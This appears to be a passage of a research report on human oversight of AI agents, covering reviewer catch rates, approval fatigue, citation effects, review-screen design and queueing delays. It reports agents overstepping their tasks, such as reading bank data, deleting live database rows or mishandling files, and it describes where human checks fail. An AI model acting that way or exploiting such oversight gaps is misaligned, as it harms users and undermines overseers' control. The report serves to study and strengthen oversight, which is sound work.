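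The checks added almost nothing in software development, where agents kept going back to the original specification. Giving the drafting agent the contract might work the same way, since it could then notice that the figure in clause 7.2 is 48,000.

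## How often do human reviewers catch the error?

The worked example for the payment chain assumed that a check right after the reading agent catches 90% of misread limits. A person doing that check could catch far fewer. Even so, 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems in a study that Wang and colleagues cite relied mainly on human evaluation.

The largest direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing harmful ran if they approved.

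Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, which Claude Code now uses by default on most plans, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to calculate the full breakdown.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
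| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the automated check. Together, they stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the check missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the best measurement so far of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through fastest from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

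### What the usage data add

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because users would also approve 97% if 3% of commands were dangerous and they refused exactly those. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that the user found a mistake either, since they may have wanted the work done another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

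About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that lets commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. These users catch no errors at this checkpoint, however carefully they would have read the request.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a more attentive reviewer would not have caught the problem from the prompt alone. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

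Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more trivial incidents in one group, that group's share of serious incidents will fall even though its users are no safer. Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

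### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since users who stop less often get more work done with its product. It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual, so the bias could go either way.

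Willison (2026), an outside critic and software developer who writes about AI security, accepts the main result that constant requests for approval don't make people safe. He points out that the automated check still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on the testers either.

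For the payment case, the nature of the error matters more than any of this. A programmer who reads a dangerous command can see that it's dangerous, whereas 84,000 euros looks ordinary in the memo. But a clerk who sees clause 7.2 beside the figure has an easier job than the testers had, because comparing two numbers takes no expertise. Because of these differences, the 13.6% result can't serve as an estimate for payment approvals, though it does show that having a competent person review an obvious danger isn't enough to ensure that it's caught.

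### Studies with higher catch rates

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate in a similar task. Thirty-four people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for instance by reading their bank transactions or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

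The catch rate varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many may have welcomed the phone call even though they hadn't asked for it, in which case the study counts a difference of opinion as a miss. Without the phone call, the catch rate would be 67.6%.

Reviewers often disagree about what deserves a refusal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A catch rate is easier to interpret when a document determines what counts as an error, as the contract does for the payment limit.

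Yan also tested a version in which a model approved harmless actions itself and sent doubtful ones to the participant. The model sent all seven excessive actions and only three necessary ones, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. A shorter queue may be necessary for careful review, but it wasn't sufficient here. These participants still approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, slightly more than those who reviewed every action.

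A coding experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether people catch errors that look fine. In it, 36 people completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the requirements, inspect the code and run their own examples, which was enough to find the fault.

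Reviewers found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39.4%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a firm can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they are about to miss an error. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although making the fix also takes time.

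More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden faults. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a payment should be reviewed by someone who knows contracts rather than someone who knows the software.

Seeing a failure seems to make reviewers more attentive for only a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second group contained just six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

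Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people supervising a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. In a second study, twelve people judged finished work and recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had seemed reasonable.

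| Study | What reviewers had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One in a session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39.4%, found and fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer | 2 of 3 tasks | 39% to 65% |

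Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the study where errors were rarest. The four studies differ in almost every other way too, so the table can't show that rarity caused the low rate, but older research makes it a likely cause.

### Rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The images were no harder, but people had learned that they rarely contained a tool and gave up searching sooner.

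An experiment in which a third of the items are wrong will therefore probably give a higher catch rate than the same reviewers would have in a firm where one payment in a hundred is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tested approval screens on scenarios where half of the proposals were malicious, warns that professionals who rarely meet violations may behave differently. Improving the agents also makes the reviewer's job harder. If the reading agent's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, fewer wrong payments would reach the clerk, but the clerk would probably miss a larger share of them.

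Data from real code reviews are consistent with growing habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of code written by agents approved 27.9% of it in the earliest tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the latest. Over the same span, the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviews also took longer, which doesn't fit the idea that reviewers simply rushed more over time, although a backlog may explain the extra time. The data don't show how many faults reviewers missed. Some of the rise in approvals could be justified if the code had improved or if reviewers had learned which agents to trust.

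### Double-checking in medicine

Hospitals have long asked one nurse to check another's work before a patient receives a dangerous drug. Researchers distinguish two kinds of check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse hears or sees that answer first. A clerk reviewing a payment is making an independent check if they open clause 7.2 and write down the limit before seeing the proposed amount. The check is primed if they read "84,000 euros, contract maximum" before opening the contract.

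The evidence for either is weaker than its place in hospital rules would suggest. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and judged only three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed.

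Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and compared what they gave with the patients' records (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses). Among doses that required a double check, those that received one did not have significantly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower.

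The second result may mean that people check better when they have a reason to, or that careful nurses both make fewer mistakes and check more often. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps. But it does show how easily a required second judgment becomes a routine in which one person reads out a number and another agrees.

A small simulation suggests that a second person can help catch some errors more than others. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check on the detection of medication errors*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a single or a double check. All the pairs using a double check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% using a single check. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 33% noticed with a double check and 9% with a single check,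 a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses could catch the wrong vial by reading its label, but they had to redo a calculation to catch the wrong dose.

### Wrong advice from a machine

A reviewer at a checkpoint starts from a machine's answer, which adds the risk of automation bias. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, many of them on computer systems that advise doctors. By their pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, a doctor who would be wrong in 10% of cases without advice would be wrong in 12.6% when the machine's advice is wrong.

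That increase is small compared with the miss rates in the newer studies, but the two measure different things. Doctors in such experiments can usually reach their own diagnosis from the patient's data and then decide whether to change it. Someone approving an agent's command or memo often has no answer of their own, so when they accept a wrong figure, they may not be giving up a better judgment. This is another reason to have the reviewer read the clause before seeing the amount.

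### Invented references that people signed

Invented references show unusually clearly how well human review works outside the laboratory, because anyone can test a reference by looking it up. A New York lawyer cited non-existent cases in 2023, and many people have done the same since. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, and by 2026 it contained more than 1,000 cases. People without a lawyer filed many of the documents in these cases, so only some of the cases involve a professional who signed a document without catching the error.

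Peer reviewers have also missed invented references. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 of them in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where several experts normally review each paper. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 papers, so about 1% contained at least one.

Neither count gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented references lawyers removed before filing, or how many papers reviewers rejected because of them. Courts and companies also find only some of the invented references that get through. But the cases show that people miss errors even when something is at stake, since lawyers risk fines and their reputation. Low stakes alone therefore can't explain the laboratory results. A likelier explanation is that many signatories never opened the sources, and that reviewers think their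 job is to judge a paper's argument, not to look up its bibliography. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, both groups had access to the evidence but lacked the fitting intention.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Green (2022) doubts that people can do the oversight that 41 government policies prescribe, and argues that the policies can also do harm. An agency can point to its human reviewer to justify using a flawed system, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would therefore require the agency to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting the system. For a firm with a payment chain, this would mean measuring what the clerk catches before counting the clerk as a safeguard.

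Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about factories and aircraft that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. With agents, people also lose practice at judgment. A clerk who stops reading contracts because an agent reads them will gradually lose the ability to tell when the agent has misread one.

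Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals as a signal when they train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will make careless approval even more likely. Each link has some support, but they present the whole loop as a risk, not something anyone has observed in a deployed system.

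The paper discusses the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. The paper's response is that search engine users evaluate a document, while agent users have to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

The coding experiment provides the best evidence against a general claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden faults that participants resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may account for some of the rise, and participants' confidence matched their results no better than before. Even so, people overseeing an agent improved within a single session. A laboratory session is too short to test for the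 long-term loss of skill that worries Mitchell and colleagues, which would take months or years to appear. They also treat the decline as preventable, proposing measures such as regular work without AI and rotating reviewers between tasks.

### Has anyone measured this at a handoff?

No published study appears to have measured how often a person reviewing a handoff between agents catches an earlier agent's error. The experiments above concern a single agent's commands, code or answers. In most of them, the reviewer could in principle find the error on the screen or by running a test, but the main difficulty at a handoff is that an earlier agent may not have passed on the evidence.

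The closest data come from a physics laboratory. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist supervised a team of agents through three series of X-ray measurements lasting more than 50 hours. A lead agent divided the work among specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. Afterwards, a model reviewed the complete message record and, for each correction, identified who had introduced, noticed and fixed the error. The scientist noticed 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three experiments.

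These are shares of the errors that somebody corrected, so as catch rates they could be too high or too low. Leaving out the errors that nobody noticed raises the scientist's share, but the agents corrected many errors before the scientist had a chance to, which lowers it. The results also cover only one scientist.

The kind of error the scientist caught is more informative than the percentages. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent correctly confirmed the setting. But a map of the results showed the scientist that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in its program. The scientist noticed the error by looking at the results rather than the instruction, which the agents had checked. In the payment chain, a clerk could likewise compare the sum with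 the supplier's past invoices.

Errors that develop over several steps may be especially hard for people to catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 20 people used each of several approval screens. The redesigned screens brought no improvement for violations that depended on several intermediate steps. The researchers suspect that a single statement about the consequences was too compressed and that reviewers may need to see the steps that led to them. An experiment this small could have missed a small benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better-worded request will help reviewers catch inherited errors.

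A firm can fill part of this gap for its own chain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether the reviewer notices. For the payment chain, the firm could alter the limit in some test memos, make sure no money can move, and count how many the clerk refuses. If the clerk refuses 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, and the true rate probably lies between 46% and 72%. The firm would have to spread the 50 test memos over several months of ordinary work. If it put them all into one week, wrong payments would no longer be rare, and the clerk would probably catch more of them than usual.

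## Do sources and work records help reviewers find errors?

A clerk who rejects only 30 of 50 planted errors might catch more with the contract clause on the screen. A citation rule gives the human reviewer a source to check. But a source can do harm if the clerk finds it reassuring and never opens it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on AI advice, distinguishes between whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they then act differently. Experiments often combine these steps, but a reviewer can fail at any of them. A clerk reviewing an 84,000 euro payment might doubt the amount and approve it anyway, or open the contract and read the wrong clause. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured suspicion or checking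 directly.

### Do people open the sources?

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer, and for others they were pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

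Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. The effect was small, as the reported test statistic implies that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

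Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). "Checking" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so they may not have read the page even then. They trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't check. Doubt may have led them to check, or a poor citation may have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

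In an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also tracked whether people opened sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system answered each question and got half of them wrong. Each participant saw three clickable sources with four of the answers, but 189 of the 308 never opened one.

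### What sources and explanations do to wrong answers

Participants saw Theta's answers alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with sources, or with both. Each question had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer meant getting the question right. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that participants rejected, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers they rejected.

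| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Without sources, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Explanations made participants more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected by ten percentage points and lowered the share of right answers they rejected by about six, but participants still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

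Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. Explanations that contradicted themselves were the exception. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The payment memo contains no such contradiction.

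Whether to show an explanation beside the sources depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the experiment, leaving out the explanation raised the catch rate by 8.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 6.5. If those differences held for 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrong, a clerk without the explanation would catch about 4 more wrong payments and stop about 62 more correct ones. If each missed wrong payment costs the firm 36,000 euros, leaving out the explanation saves money as long as each false alarm costs less than about 2,500 euros. A firm that only counted correct decisions would show the explanation, because correct payments are much more common than wrong ones.

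When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may be because more careful people opened more sources. Most of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the pages were real and generally accurate. One likely reason is that each link led to a whole web page, where the reader had to find the relevant sentence.

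### Putting the passage beside the claim

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of showing reviewers that sentence. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, after an AI checker had researched each one on the web. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence, and its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them. A firm would probably escalate claims like these to a person.

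The researchers split the raters into ten groups averaging about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's work. A list of search results alone made almost no difference. When the screen also showed short, word-for-word quotations from the pages, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Quotations helped most when the checker had reached the right verdict, even though the raters in this group didn't see it. On those sentences, 79.3% of ratings were correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When the checker's verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The two figures without help would average about 67%, not the reported 69.3%, so the size of the overall gain is a little uncertain.)

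In a later round, with about 470 raters in each group, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. The raters came from the same pool and had improved with practice. Their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. This result may not apply to a clerk who reviews payments. All the raters could search the web, so practised ones may have found the same evidence themselves. Even an experienced clerk can't do that if they receive only the memo.

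### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Some of Jain and colleagues' raters saw the checker's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations. When the verdict was right, their accuracy was 86%, the highest of any group. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the help did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, but showing it with a confidence score did. Among the more practised raters, showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together led to lower overall accuracy than giving no help.

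The researchers also showed raters two opposing cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This didn't mislead the raters when the checker was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the checker was right.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, by Law, Li and colleagues (2026), seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers built a chatbot that links each figure in its answer to the steps of the analysis behind it. In one experiment, 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. For example, one put American visits at "over 2,000 times" the Colombian number when the actual figure was 1,844 times. Participants saw the statements alone, with program code, or with a panel showing the linked steps and results.

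| What participants saw | Wrong statements | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Program code and its output | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| Linked steps and results | −2.17 | 2.79 |

But the panel also marked each wrong figure in red, together with the result that contradicted it, and these marks were always right. In a companion experiment with another 90 people, the panel had no red marks, but there were also no wrong statements to find. The two experiments don't show how well people would spot an error from the linked steps alone, or what they would do if the software marked a correct figure as wrong.

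The code group had no verdict to follow. On average, they rated wrong statements almost exactly in the middle of the scale, although the code and its output contained what they needed to find the errors. Only 3 of the 30 people in this group described their coding skills as advanced or expert. Evidence that is hard to read may make people doubt a claim without enabling them to reject it.

The two studies are consistent if a verdict's usefulness depends on how often it is right. A program that compares 84,000 with 48,000 is very reliable once it has both numbers, so its warning should be prominent. If a blurred scan makes the checker's result uncertain, showing its guess first could mislead the clerk on the claims where the firm most needs an independent judgment.

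### Which work records reveal an agent's errors?

Reviewers can settle a single claim by checking its source, but they may also need to know what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a web-browsing agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, also with screenshots.

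| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Only twelve people took part, and each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. The order is still plausible. A flowchart of the payment chain would show one agent reading the contract, another drafting a memo and a third preparing a transfer. Those steps are all sensible, but the chart would not reveal that the first agent had misread a number. A specification could list "stays within the yearly limit" as a requirement and "no earlier payments this year" as an assumption, and the clerk could check both.

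The researchers then added a specification to the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary record. The table includes Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

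| Measure | Ordinary record | With specification | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The paper's percentages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary record. With so few people, the estimates are very imprecise. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the specification could have made judgments noticeably worse or much better.

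The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is the most worrying result, though its interval also starts close to zero. The screen showed a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong. The ticks repeated the agent's own verdict but looked like an independent check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. A safer version would list the requirements but leave the boxes empty for the reviewer to fill in.

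### A review screen for the payment limit

The better of the two payment requests described earlier had the clerk enter the limit before seeing the proposed transfer. These experiments suggest how to design that first step more exactly. The screen could turn the reading agent's claim into a sentence with two gaps:

> The firm may pay this supplier up to ______ euros per ______.
>
> Clause 7.2, page 9 of the signed contract: [image of the whole clause and the text around it]
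>
> Later documents that mention clause 7.2: none found. [Open the contract folder]
>
> Assumption to check: the firm has made no other payments under this limit. [Open the payment history]
>
> Continue / I can't answer from this clause

The gaps show the clerk what to look for without revealing the agent's figure. The clerk has to read the clause to fill them in, but could answer yes to "Does clause 7.2 support this payment?" without reading it. The screen must also come before the memo. A clerk who has already read "84,000 euros, contract maximum" could type that number without looking at the clause, and the software would record that two checks agreed even though the clerk had checked nothing.

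After the clerk answers, the screen can show the agent's figure and the result of any automated check. If the figures differ, the software shouldn't mark either as wrong, because the clerk may have mistyped. The clerk then rereads the clause to see which figure it supports.

The clerk can choose "I can't answer from this clause" when digits are blurred or the clause refers to an annex. Without that option, a clerk who wants to finish the task has to guess. The list of later documents helps the clerk avoid relying on an outdated clause. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for this kind of information about what the agent had looked for and not found.

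A general warning that AI can make mistakes would probably add little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which such a warning did not affect whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. A note on this screen that the reading agent often confuses digits in scanned contracts would be more useful than a general warning.

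Showing the passage beside the claim has the best support of these features, because it was tested in a randomised comparison. The evidence for the gaps is weaker, and nobody appears to have tested the complete screen on payments. The screen also covers only the limit, so the clerk would still have to check details such as the supplier's account number against a different document. Adding a question for every field could make filling in the form routine, so the firm should reserve such questions for facts that could cause a serious loss if wrong.

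### What it costs to make people read

Researchers call designs that make people think before they can accept a machine's advice "cognitive forcing". Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such designs reduced over-reliance, for instance by requiring people to decide before they saw the advice. In one of them, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the designs on nutrition decisions where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. The payment screen requires a little more than an initial decision, because the clerk has to take the answer from a document.

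Reading sources takes time. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but left them closed. The difference is only a rough guide, because participants chose whether to open them. Reading one clause on the same screen should take less time than searching a web page, but finding a limit that depends on several amendments could take much longer.

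Satisfaction is a poor guide to which screen works better, so a firm that asked its clerks which one they preferred could end up with the less effective one. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. For wrong answers, the average rating was 3.90 with sources alone and 5.44 with sources and an explanation, although participants caught more errors without the explanation. Participants were also more confident in their own answers when sources were present, whether Theta was right or wrong.

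In the comparison of work records, participants ranked the specification highest on average. It helped them recognise the most errors, though it took them the longest. Their rankings varied widely, and some put it last.

The firm could plant errors to find out which screen works better, but the test would have to be fairly large. If the true catch rate is 60% with one screen and 75% with the other, the firm would need about 150 planted errors per screen for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

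## What do checkpoints cost in waiting time and attention?

A payment that stops at a checkpoint has to wait for the clerk, and so do the payments queued behind it. Each review also uses some of the clerk's attention, so the next payment may get a less careful look. Making the clerk read clause 7.2 first probably improves each review but also makes it longer.

### How long does a request wait?

The simplest model has one reviewer, who takes requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random times, at an average rate of *a* per hour. The reviewer can handle *m* requests an hour, so reviews take 1/*m* hours on average. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

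Let W be the average time from request to decision. A new request finds L unfinished ones on average, and the reviewer needs 1/m hours for each of those and for the new one, so W = (L + 1)/m. Since a requests arrive each hour and each stays for W hours, L = aW. Combining the two gives

W = 1/(m − a).

If a review takes three minutes on average, m is 20. The last column of the table shows the results with two equally fast reviewers sharing the queue.

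| Requests an hour | Time the single reviewer is busy | Average time to decision, one reviewer | Average time to decision, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

At 20 requests an hour or more, a single reviewer's queue keeps growing. Just below that limit, one more request an hour adds a lot of waiting. The queue holds 9 requests on average at 18 an hour and 19 at 19 an hour, so the extra request adds ten hours of waiting, one for itself and nine for other requests.

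A second reviewer nearly eliminates the queue, but at 18 requests an hour each reviewer is idle more than half the time. If a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour, hiring the second one is worthwhile if delaying a request by an hour costs at least about 5 euros.

The formula is only a rough guide. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time at 18 requests an hour would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. Agents that send their requests in bursts would make the average longer.

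Waits at successive checkpoints add up. A request takes 90 minutes on average to pass three checkpoints if each has its own reviewer and receives 18 requests an hour. Using the same clerk for several checkpoints is worse. If nine payments arrive an hour, each takes about 5.5 minutes with one review but an hour with two, because the clerk then receives 18 requests an hour. With two reviews per payment, a tenth payment an hour would overload the clerk.

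Agents also work when reviewers don't. If a clerk works from nine to five on weekdays, a request arriving at a random time of the week waits an average of 15 hours for the clerk to be at work. If two requests arrive every hour, day and night, 128 are waiting on Monday morning. The clerk needs about seven hours to clear them, although a whole week's requests take only 17 hours to review.

The longer a request waits, the more likely the facts behind it have changed. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, can tie an approval to an exact code change but not to a fixed copy of the evidence.

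### Has anyone measured the delay?

No published study appears to report how long deployed agents wait for a person's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval steps in 15 production systems but only 5 academic papers. A firm can easily measure this wait itself, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing so, along with tracking the rates of edits and rejections, to test whether approval is more than a formality. A very short wait can mean that the reviewer didn't check the request, as when a clerk approves a payment in four seconds without reading the clause.

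The data on how much delay firms will accept are better. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed teams that run agents and interviewed 20 of them. Of the 53 teams that answered a question on response time, 66% could accept minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and the other five needed immediate answers, for example in phone conversations. These answers concern the agent's own response time, so a team that accepts a ten-minute wait for an agent may not accept waiting a weekend for a human reviewer.

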